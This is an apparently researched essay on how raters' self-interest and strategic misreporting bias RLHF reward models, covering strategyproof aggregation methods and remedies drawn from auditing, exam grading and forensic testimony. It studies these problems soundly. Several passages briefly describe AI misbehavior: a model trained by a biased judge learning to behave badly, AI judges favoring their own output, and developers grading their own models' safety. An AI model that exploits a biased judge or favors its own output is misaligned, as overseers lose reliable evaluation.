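A pilot would have to measure the correlation between ratings from the same person. If it were 0.3, detecting a 5-point shift would take about 1,470 raters across the three groups, roughly as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM. At the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, an hour's work from each would cost about £13,000, plus bonuses and fees. If a fifth of choices were random, the 5-point shift would shrink to 4 and the experiment would need over 50% more raters. Asking each person for more ratings would help little, because those ratings would be correlated.

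These numbers measure the difference in ratings. To test whether that difference carries over to reward models, the researchers could train a separate copy of an existing reward model on each group's choices. They would then use each copy to score new answers about dividing bonuses, related questions such as overtime or scholarships, and unrelated subjects. If the reward models fit the choices well, a 5-point shift should change the average score difference between the two kinds of recommendation by about 0.2.

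Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this bias. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a large preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the response it scored higher changed in 11% of them. Swapping labels on close comparisons did far more damage than swapping them on clear ones. A rater's stake can also change the majority's choice most easily when the comparison is close.

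The researchers would also have to retrain the models on different random samples of raters from each group. Retraining on the same ratings with different random starting points would measure chance variation in training but not in who took part. Finally, they could have a language model write 64 answers to each new question and select the one each reward model scores highest. If the selected answers favored pay by output more often with the model trained on high-output workers' ratings than with the one trained on onlookers' ratings, the stake would have changed which answer a user receives.

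Money is the easiest stake to randomize, but the same design could also test loyalty to a client. Researchers could tell half of the onlookers that the company paying their flat fee had trained its model to recommend pay by output. In the company-valuation experiments, agents on a flat fee still favored their clients. If the onlookers who knew the company's preference also favored it, a flat fee would not be enough to make paid raters impartial.

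## Raters who misreport to steer the model

Suppose three raters want an AI's content filter set to 2, 4 and 9, and the developer uses the mean, 5. If the third rater reports 21 instead of 9, the mean rises to 9, the setting that rater wants. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 4 whether the third rater reports 9, 21 or 2,100. The third rater could change the median only by reporting less than 4, and the first only by reporting more than 4, and either change would move it further from the setting that rater wants. The second rater already has the setting they want.

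A method of combining reports is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof here because each rater prefers settings closer to their own ideal. The economist Hervé Moulin analyzed this condition in 1980.

Limiting the scale to 0–10 would reduce the effect of the third rater's lie, but that rater would still have a reason to lie. If all three knew one another's wishes and kept adjusting their reports, they would end up reporting 0, 2 and 10. The mean would be 4, so in this example the result when everyone lies is the median of what the raters actually want. Honest raters do worst when only some of the others exaggerate.

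Unlike self-serving bias, strategic misreporting is deliberate, so researchers can analyze it as a game between raters who know what they want. Most of the evidence below consists of proofs and simulations, which show what a strategic rater could gain but not how often paid raters try to steer the model.

### What one strategic rater can do

Raters influence a chatbot's many features only indirectly, by choosing between answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model k raters, each of whom values an answer by a weighted sum of known features, such as length or politeness. Each rater compares n pairs of answers and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their true weights if they are honest and false weights if they are strategic. The developer wants the model with the highest average benefit to the raters,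 which economists call social welfare. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to benefit more by using false weights than by choosing honestly.

One of the paper's examples has two raters, two features and two answers. Rater 1 values only the first feature and rater 2 values only the second, but rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
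| True benefit to rater 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True benefit to rater 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Benefit that rater 1 falsely reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Rater 1's lie causes a method that maximizes the reported total to switch from A to B, so rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.50. A similar lie works against a method that protects whoever benefits least, because rater 1 can pretend to be the one who would suffer under A.

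Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the achievable benefit by misreporting. Suppose ten raters each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gains nothing from A and 0.01 from B. The eleventh rater claims to love B's layout, which nobody actually cares about, and reports a benefit of 10.1. The method picks B because 10.1 exceeds A's total of 10, and the actual total benefit falls from 10 to 0.01.

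That result depends on two features of the method the paper analyzes. The method estimates each rater's benefits separately before adding them up, and it lets one rater claim a benefit as large as all the others' combined. Ordinary RLHF pools raters' choices, so a rater who makes 1% of the choices on a question can change at most 1% of them. A strategic rater can still change the outcome of close comparisons, especially if a few people supply much of the data, but cannot overrule everyone else by claiming a huge benefit.

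### The cost of making honesty the best policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method with k raters will, in some cases, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 1% with 100 raters. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the loss comes from the method itself and not from errors in estimating what people want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof treats training as an election in which the possible answers are the candidates. Every rater gets a benefit of 1 from their favorite answer, just under 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently showed that if voters can rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule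 that doesn't involve chance is dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their way. The training method must therefore either obey one rater or always choose between the same two answers.

Both possibilities can result in a low total benefit. Suppose the dictator likes A best and B second, while everyone else likes B best and A least. The method picks A, for a total benefit of about 1, although B would give nearly k. If the method can choose only between two fixed answers, all the raters may want something else, leaving a total close to zero.

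Choosing the dictator at random does not solve the problem. If ten raters each have a different favorite but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, a randomly chosen rater's favorite gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice gives 9.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like this, together with Gibbard's later theorem about voting rules that involve chance, to extend the proof to randomized methods.

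These are worst cases, and they don't arise in the filter example because it limits the preferences people can have. Someone whose ideal setting is 9 cannot prefer 4 to 5, whereas the election theorem allows every possible ranking.

### Taking the median of many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction to design a nearly strategyproof method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own choices, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that would do best under the least favorable medians within those margins.

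The key assumption is that the developer can set every feature independently within a fixed range. The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the feature's median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. A rater who likes politeness gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight cannot move a negative median above zero, and pretending to dislike politeness could only make the result worse for that rater.

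If the developer could see the raters' weights directly, honesty would always be the best strategy. But the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices, and errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median, so raters may still gain a little by exaggerating. The upper bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves it. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of behavior that a false report might produce, not just the behavior of the best model.

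The bound on lost welfare has two parts. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the first part is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), which grows with the number of raters unless each of them also does more comparisons. Doubling the raters would require about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part constant.

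These assumptions are hard to meet, because features often conflict in practice and a fixed list of them may omit things raters care about. For example, an answer cannot be both as brief and as thorough as possible.

The claim that welfare approaches the optimum as raters are added is also flawed because its proof uses the median to estimate the average, which works if preferences are spread symmetrically but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the average benefit of the information is +0.2, so it should stay. But 80% of raters would rather not see it, so the median is −1, and adding raters would not bring the median closer to the average. The limit on what raters gain by lying does not depend on this step. But even when using the median leads raters to report their preferences honestly, the result can fail to reflect how much the minority stands to lose.

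### The voting rule inside ordinary RLHF

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) give RLHF as a leading example of a system that combines people's preferences by a voting rule its designers did not knowingly choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rule is the Borda count, which in an election gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. In RLHF, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

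The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares all three pairs honestly, A wins 8 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none, so A gets the highest score. The two raters who prefer B can change this by falsely choosing C over A. A then wins only 6 comparisons and C wins 2, while B still wins 7 and takes first place.

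These raters told the truth whenever they compared A with B, the two leading answers, but lied about a bad answer that was never likely to win. A developer who checked only the comparisons between A and B would therefore find nothing wrong. Comparisons in which one answer is obviously better could help catch strategic raters as well as careless ones, although a strategic rater who recognized the test could pass it.

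### Voting on one question at a time

Some strategyproof rules do not need a median. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, and assumes that people value each option by a weighted sum of its known features.

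Under query-by-query voting, the developer works out which option each person would choose on every question and settles each question by a separate vote. The vote can use simple majority or any other rule in which an extra vote for an option never counts against it. A false report can only change someone's vote to the option they like less, so nobody gains by lying.

Under random dictatorship, the developer picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows that person's preferences. Lying has no effect if a person isn't picked and can only hurt them if they are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the developer can replace the lottery with a single model that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another. This model can give each person the same expected benefit as the lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

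These findings are compatible with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who claimed only that strategyproof methods can reduce welfare, not that they are impossible. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, typically when a minority cares a great deal and the majority slightly prefers the opposite. In the Pell Grant example, always including the information gives the highest average benefit, but a random dictator would include it 20% of the time and a majority vote never would.

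The papers also study different decisions. The election theorem behind the 1/k result concerns a single choice among three or more answers, where a rater can lie about one answer to help another. A rater can't do this in a separate vote between two options, but a set of such votes may not identify one best answer. If three raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An AI that chooses between only two of the answers at a time can follow each vote, but a chatbot that has to choose one reply from all three will go against one of the majorities.

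Finally, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the developer already has a report of each person's preferences and only has to combine them. Kleine Buening and colleagues also include the earlier step of inferring those preferences from a limited number of noisy choices, which is why their method is only approximately strategyproof.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof if raters always choose the option they prefer and the AI is later asked the same mix of questions. If raters' choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, raters can gain by exaggerating. Someone who slightly prefers A might choose it 62% of the time, but would have more influence by choosing it every time. This misreporting is mild because the rater always names the right favorite and hides only how weak the preference is. If everyone does it, though, the data no longer show how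 strongly people feel.

This seems to contradict the Borda example, in which raters with no randomness in their choices gained by lying. The results differ because the AI uses the scores differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that searches for the answer with the highest score, so the two raters who falsely chose C over A got B and lost nothing by lying. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the AI repeatedly chooses between two options, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The same lie would make it choose C over A more often, which the liars would regret. Developers usually optimize a chatbot toward high scores, so the Borda result is probably the better guide to RLHF.

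Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare these rules lose in practice by applying them to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, and to 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, because the pattern that produces the worst case did not occur. It still left some people worse off than if the AI had chosen at random. The analysis assumed the recorded choices were honest, so it did not test whether people would try to manipulate the rules.

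### Charging for influence or making raters earn it

Another approach is to charge raters for the effect of their reports. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several hospitals, or departments of one company, sharing a model and its training cost. Each group reports how much it values different answers. Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its preferences, for example by understating how much it values its least favorite answer.

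Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, a standard tool in auction theory that charges each participant for the loss its report causes the others. Suppose the legal department values version A of a model at 6, while sales values version B at 4 and support values B at 1. If all three report truthfully, A wins by 6 to 5. If sales claims that B is worth 6 to it, B wins by 7 to 6. Legal then loses 6 and support gains 1, so sales must pay their combined loss of 5. Since B is worth only 4 to sales, lying leaves it worse off by 1.

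With the right payments, each group does best by reporting its preferences honestly, whatever the other groups report. This remains approximately true when the developer measures preferences with some error. Experiments with language models confirmed that groups could gain by misreporting when there were no payments, and that the payments removed this incentive.

Charging for influence suits customers who are buying a model, but it would be strange to charge contractors who are paid hourly to rate answers. Rawat describes older schemes that instead pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's when nobody can check which answers are true. To deter misreporting, the payment must exceed what a rater could gain by steering the model. If most raters share a bias, a scheme that rewards agreement may also reward that bias.

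Developers can also reward accuracy with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask raters to state the probability that one answer will prove better than another. When the developer later learns which answer customers preferred, it updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. Raters minimize their expected squared error by reporting what they believe. For example, a rater who thinks A has a 60% chance of proving better expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%.

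Other ways to reward accuracy can encourage exaggeration. In an example from *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), a worker receives a weight of 1 for a forecast within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one that misses by between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting it honestly, but 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

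In these models, raters want a larger weight and do not care directly what the AI does. Hao and Duan (2024) find that the median is no longer strategyproof under this assumption, because each rater wants the developer to use their report and will move it toward the others' reports. The median was strategyproof in the filter example because the raters cared about the setting and not about whose report determined it. A developer therefore has to know what raters want before choosing a method to keep them honest.

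Reweighting also requires an outcome to check raters' answers against. The 2026 paper applies it to questions such as whether a road was congested, which a platform can later verify with data from nearly 40,000 sensors under California's roads. There is no comparable data for verifying whether a chatbot was fair to an absent friend. The 2024 version uses customers' later preferences instead, but customers may also benefit from the behavior being judged. If they like flattery, raters who correctly predict this will gain influence.

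### Honest reports of a biased judgment

Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to lie about what one wants, but they do not correct a sincere judgment that self-interest has already biased. Suppose three raters would judge the fairest filter settings to be 3, 4 and 5 if they had no stake in the outcome. Each benefits from a stricter filter, however, and sincerely comes to favor a setting 3 points higher, so they report 6, 7 and 8. The median rises from 4 to 7, just as the mean does, although nobody has misreported.

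The median limits the influence of a biased minority. If only the third rater has a stake and reports 8, the median stays at 4. This protects against any extreme report, sincere or not, but fails when most raters share the bias. Random dictatorship protects even less, because a biased rater sometimes decides the outcome alone. Payments based on the harm to others do not help either, because the developer calculates that harm from the others' reports, which may also be biased.

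Reweighting is a partial exception, because a sincerely biased rater who makes inaccurate forecasts will lose influence if the developer can later observe the truth. But a rater who is accurate on hundreds of routine questions and biased on the few that affect them could keep a high weight.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether ratings express genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. Self-serving bias raises a slightly different problem. A rater who has come to believe that the landlord's answer is fairer has no reason to lie, but even a genuine and stable preference may be the wrong answer to the question the developer asked.

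Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, models a biased judge without assuming dishonesty. Two AI models compete for a human judge's approval, and each can behave well or badly. If only one behaves well, the judge usually rewards it but makes a mistake with probability ε. If both behave the same way, they share a reward of 1. Over repeated rounds, the behavior that earns more reward becomes more common.

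A neutral judge splits the reward about equally when the models behave alike, so both learn to behave well. But if ε is 0.1 and the judge favors the second model, giving the first only 0.05 when both behave well, the first does better by behaving badly, because the judge's mistakes then earn it 0.1. Mattsson concludes that a biased judge trains one model to behave well and the other to behave badly.

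That outcome follows if the judge treats the models more equally when both behave badly. If the judge is just as biased in that case, as Mattsson assumes, the payoffs imply that neither model settles on one behavior. The second model could also get away with behaving badly, which would give the first an incentive to behave well again, and the cycle would repeat. Either way, the judge no longer reliably trains both models to behave well.

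The model is very simple, and the bias has to be extreme to have this effect. It also covers favoritism toward one AI model for any reason, not specifically by a judge who gains from the result. As Mattsson points out, the judge may sincerely prefer the favored model's writing style. In that case, a method that made honesty the best strategy wouldn't change any of the judge's choices.

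## Outside graders, random assignment and rotation

Strategyproof methods change how a developer combines ratings but leave the same people judging. Regulators and school systems have tried changing who judges whom, and researchers have measured the results. None of these studies involved AI, but most followed professionals at work for several years, so they can show whether a remedy works outside the laboratory.

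### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. When researchers studied the system, factories were paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

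Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

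The colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit protects the plant without looking suspiciously low. Auditors gave such readings even to some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a number cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant was within the limit.

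The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average also depends on a few extreme readings, since capping the top 1% roughly halves the estimated reduction. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over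 the limit, but usually did so when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. More truthful reports therefore mainly changed the behavior of plants that risked those penalties.

The researchers did not vary random assignment, central payment and re-checking separately, because they had too few plants and expected some of the measures to fail on their own. For example, an auditor who faces re-checks can still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants choose whom to hire. Bonuses for accuracy began a year later, and reported pollution at the plants in the new system immediately rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at every plant in the new system at the same time, so this was not a randomized test. Tentative evidence suggests that re-checking also helped. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately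 if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit.

### Teachers grading their own school's exams

New York's teachers inflated exam scores with much less to gain than Gujarat's auditors, who had an obvious financial reason to please the plants. During the 2000s, high school students in New York State needed at least 55 or 65 points out of 100 on Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate, depending on their diploma and when they started. Teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams.

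*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. There were too few scores just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them. Without manipulation, the number of students should change smoothly from one score to the next. The researchers estimate that teachers inflated about 6% of all exams, including 44% of those that would otherwise have narrowly failed. Tests for younger students, which the state graded centrally, showed no such pattern.

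Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers inflated scores for money or to protect their schools. Inflation was more common before the state and city began holding schools accountable for exam results. In an experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting performance targets, teachers inflated 41% of near misses, compared with 44% at schools without the offer. Teachers also inflated scores on exams that were not required for graduation. The researchers think teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

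Teachers were less likely to raise a narrowly failing score if the student had a record of absences or bad behavior, which fits the earlier evidence that people judge those they like more leniently. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. Students who should have failed apparently missed the chance to retake the exam and learn the material properly.

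Changing the grading rules stopped the practice. For years, schools had to regrade math and science exams that scored from 60 to 64, which gave teachers an official chance to find the missing points. Newspapers exposed the suspicious scores in February 2011, and in May the state banned re-scoring. The next year, the city began a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded exams at central sites. By June 2013, all schools used central grading. The table shows the estimated share of near misses that teachers inflated to 65 or more.

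| June exams | Grading rules | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-scoring allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school, re-scoring banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | About 0% | About 0% |

The bad publicity may explain some of the drop in 2011. The 2012 comparison is more convincing because both groups of schools had experienced the scandal and the ban, but only the pilot schools stopped inflating scores. The city did not select the pilot schools at random, though students in both groups had similar earlier test results. Dee and colleagues add that no school combined central grading with the old re-scoring rule, so central grading alone might not have stopped the inflation.

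The old rule would have raised pass rates even if every teacher had been honest. If a borderline exam has a 50% chance of passing each time someone grades it, re-grading only the failures raises its chance of passing to 75%. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges re-checked a random sample regardless of the first result. A developer that repeats a safety test only after a narrow failure biases the result in the same way as the New York rule.

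### Experts who know which side hired them

Random assignment does not make people impartial if they know whom they are working for. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. They misled some into believing the prosecution had hired them and others into believing the defense had.

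Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experts were deceived. They attended free training, then returned a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A retired lawyer posing as a prosecutor or a defense attorney spoke with them for 15 minutes. Only four experts guessed that the job was not real.

The experts scored three main cases on a checklist of psychopathic traits, where 30 points or more is usually considered dangerous. Those on the prosecution side gave scores about three points higher on average than those on the defense side. Across all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher 29% of the time, though ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The bias was smaller on a more standardized measure of risk, and UVA Health notes that not every expert was biased.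 Because nobody worked for a neutral party, the experiment cannot show which side distorted the scores more.

These experts resembled the flat-fee agents in the company-valuation experiments. Some may have hoped for more work, but a brief meeting was apparently enough to create loyalty. Seeing their scores did not convince the experts that they were biased. According to Pacific Standard, experts in public service suspected private practitioners of bias, and older and younger experts suspected each other.

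In real cases, experts can also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in US jurisdictions with the death penalty. Eighteen would evaluate capital defendants for the defense but not for the prosecution, and most of them would also do so for the court. These eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would accept work from anyone. Another 42 refused all capital cases. Assigning cases at random would prevent experts from choosing a side, but it would still leave out those who refuse capital cases altogether.

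Loyalty can also affect how experts explain a judgment without changing the judgment itself. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people trained in credibility assessment, many of them students, to review a summary of a child sexual abuse case while imagining that the defense, the accessory prosecution or the court had hired them. Their ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, but those in the defense role emphasized evidence against it more than those in the accessory prosecution role did. Having participants compare the evidence systematically under several hypotheses did not reduce this difference.

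Real evaluators also differ in how they report their findings. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that defense evaluators favored figures that made offenders look less dangerous, such as five-year reoffending rates, while prosecution evaluators favored ten-year rates. A developer that trains a model on raters' written critiques should therefore check the critiques for bias even if the scores look balanced.

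### Replacing the auditor

Rotation is meant to prevent the loyalty that can develop when one person judges the same party for years. Under Gujarat's old system, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, yet false readings were common. Limiting how long an auditor stays probably does little good if the plant can choose an equally lenient successor.

Most of the evidence on rotation comes from financial auditing, where rules often require the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague from the same firm. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses Chinese records of audit adjustments, the changes that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. ACCA (2018), an accountancy body, reports that auditors made adjustments in 77% of cases in a partner's final year and 75% in a new partner's first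 year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. The adjustments reduced profits nearly twice as often as they increased them.

Adjustments rose in the final year, before the new partner had taken over. The outgoing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work. If so, telling raters that someone else will review their judgments could help even before the review takes place. However, more adjustments do not necessarily mean a better audit, since some companies may have submitted worse drafts in those years.

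*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) found little benefit from the fresh look a new audit partner brings in the United States. The study covered 3,333 clients of six large audit firms and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. Most measures of audit quality did not vary with how long the partner had served. The main exception was that companies announced more corrections to previously published accounts in the two years after a rotation. New partners may have found old mistakes, but the overall evidence that a fresh look helps was weak.

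After a rotation, audit hours rose because the new partners had to learn about their clients, but fees fell. For larger clients, new partners often shadowed their predecessors before taking over. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, adds that replacing several members of the team at once was more disruptive.

Rotation rules may still be useful despite these results. US partners must leave a client after five years, so the study could not observe what happens when they stay longer. Gipper and colleagues suggest that this limit, together with strict oversight, may be enough to prevent a decline in audit quality. They also cite earlier studies in which mandatory partner rotation improved audits, made them worse or had no effect.

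Replacing the whole audit firm could bring a more independent view, but it loses more knowledge of the client. Gipper and colleagues examined 431 changes of firm. In the first year, the new auditors worked longer hours for lower fees and were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. Inspectors were also more likely to find problems with the audit itself. The researchers think unfamiliarity with the client explains both results, although the new auditors could also have reported more weaknesses because they took a fresh look. The changes were not compulsory, and companies in difficulty may be more likely to change auditors, so the results are weak evidence about compulsory rotation. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation in 2002, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

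Old relationships can survive rotation. China allows audit partners to return to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that partners returned more often when the client had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended. Returning partners also tended to treat their former clients more favorably. CUHK Business School also warns that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors can make rotation less effective.

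The Regents study suggests another limit. A subject department's past rate of inflation strongly predicted its later rate if the same teachers remained, but predicted almost nothing if they had all changed. The habit seems to have belonged to particular groups of teachers more than to their schools. But inflation was so widespread that moving teachers permanently between schools might only have moved the habit. Under central grading, by contrast, teachers graded the work of students from other schools.

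### Blind second ratings

For people who rate AI answers, the best-supported remedy is a second rating by an outsider who doesn't see the first rating or know which company or model version produced the answer. The second raters should judge a random sample of answers and come from a group that does not share the first group's stake. For example, if landlords rated answers about a dispute with tenants, a second group made up entirely of landlords would mostly confirm the first group's biased ratings.

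Re-rating 20% of comparisons would add about a fifth to the cost of rating if both groups of raters earned the same wage. It would be slow to identify a biased individual, because AI ratings can't be checked against a direct measurement, as pollution reports can be checked against a meter. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a rater chooses the company's newest model 10 percentage points more often than the second raters do on the same comparisons. With that level of agreement, about 210 re-rated comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The rater would have to complete about 1,050 comparisons before 210 had been re-rated. Combining the results for a whole team would reveal a shared bias sooner.

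Gujarat's accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because paying raters to match the second group would also reward them for sharing its biases. A bonus is safer for questions with checkable answers, such as whether code runs or a quotation is accurate.

AI researchers already use parts of this approach, as in the blinded comparison described earlier. OpenAI had a separate group of raters evaluate InstructGPT, which guarded against a model that pleased only the people who had trained it, but both groups worked for OpenAI.

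### Random assignment and independent pay

Developers should also assign comparisons at random among qualified raters, instead of letting raters or product teams choose. In the earlier worked example, suppose one rater in ten benefits from the worse answer and the rest have no stake. If the raters who benefit take all the comparisons that affect them, the worse answer wins 62% of the time. With random assignment, it wins about 40% of the time. Random assignment doesn't help if every rater benefits.

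Software can make these assignments cheaply, but each specialist subject needs several qualified raters, which costs more than relying on one expert. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and raters who judge complicated medical or legal work could also need them. Raters should be able to decline distressing material, but developers should record who declines what, because refusals can skew the remaining pool, as they do among forensic experts. Random assignment is impractical for ordinary feedback from chatbot users because each user rates answers to their own questions.

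Even when contractors earn a flat wage, the developer or its supplier can decide who gets more work. Under the Gujarat model, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent organization would choose and pay the raters. Gujarat's fee was nearly double the average price under the old system, partly because conducting an audit costs more than inventing its results. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's total cost, including cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300.

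An AI fund would need its own staff and would have to show unreleased models to outsiders. These drawbacks are easier to justify for ratings that decide whether a model is safe to release than for routine comparisons of writing style. Central payment would not remove every source of bias. New York's teachers inflated scores without a clear financial motive, and the forensic experts favored their side even though they were paid a flat fee. So raters who are paid independently should still not know whose model they are judging.

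### Rotating pools of raters

Rater rotation means regularly reassigning raters so that none keeps a lasting tie to the party they judge. For example, a group that has rated one company's chatbot for six months could move to another company's. The evidence for rotation is weaker than the evidence for outside grading, and the right interval is unknown. Rotation would probably help most where a small group supplies most of the data, as at one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, because a few raters' loyalties could affect much of it.

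New raters need training, and they may have different tastes. If scores rise after a change of raters, the developer could mistake greater leniency for a better model. To prevent this, the old and new groups could both rate the same few hundred answers before the handover. The developer would pay twice for those ratings but could measure how far the groups' standards differ. Replacing a quarter of the group at a time would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once, but the departing raters should not be the only ones training their replacements, because they could pass on their biases.

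## AI developers assessing their own systems

Rotating raters does little to reduce bias when every available rater works for the company under review. A developer that judges its own model safe to release can start selling it sooner, and employees who own shares gain too. The managers who approve a release therefore have a much larger stake than contractors who compare answers. Using an AI judge does not remove the problem, because models tend to favor their own output.

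Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires outside evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's own shareholding staff would not meet this requirement. Yet Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most public information about the risks of AI still comes from the companies that build it.

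In 2026, outsiders had an unusual chance to use Anthropic's private data to check the company's assessment of how much AI was speeding up its own research. Such a speedup matters for safety because, if models help build their successors, people have less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives. Since the case involves one company's real assessments rather than an experiment, it is easier to see where the company and the outsiders differed than why.

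### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of them.

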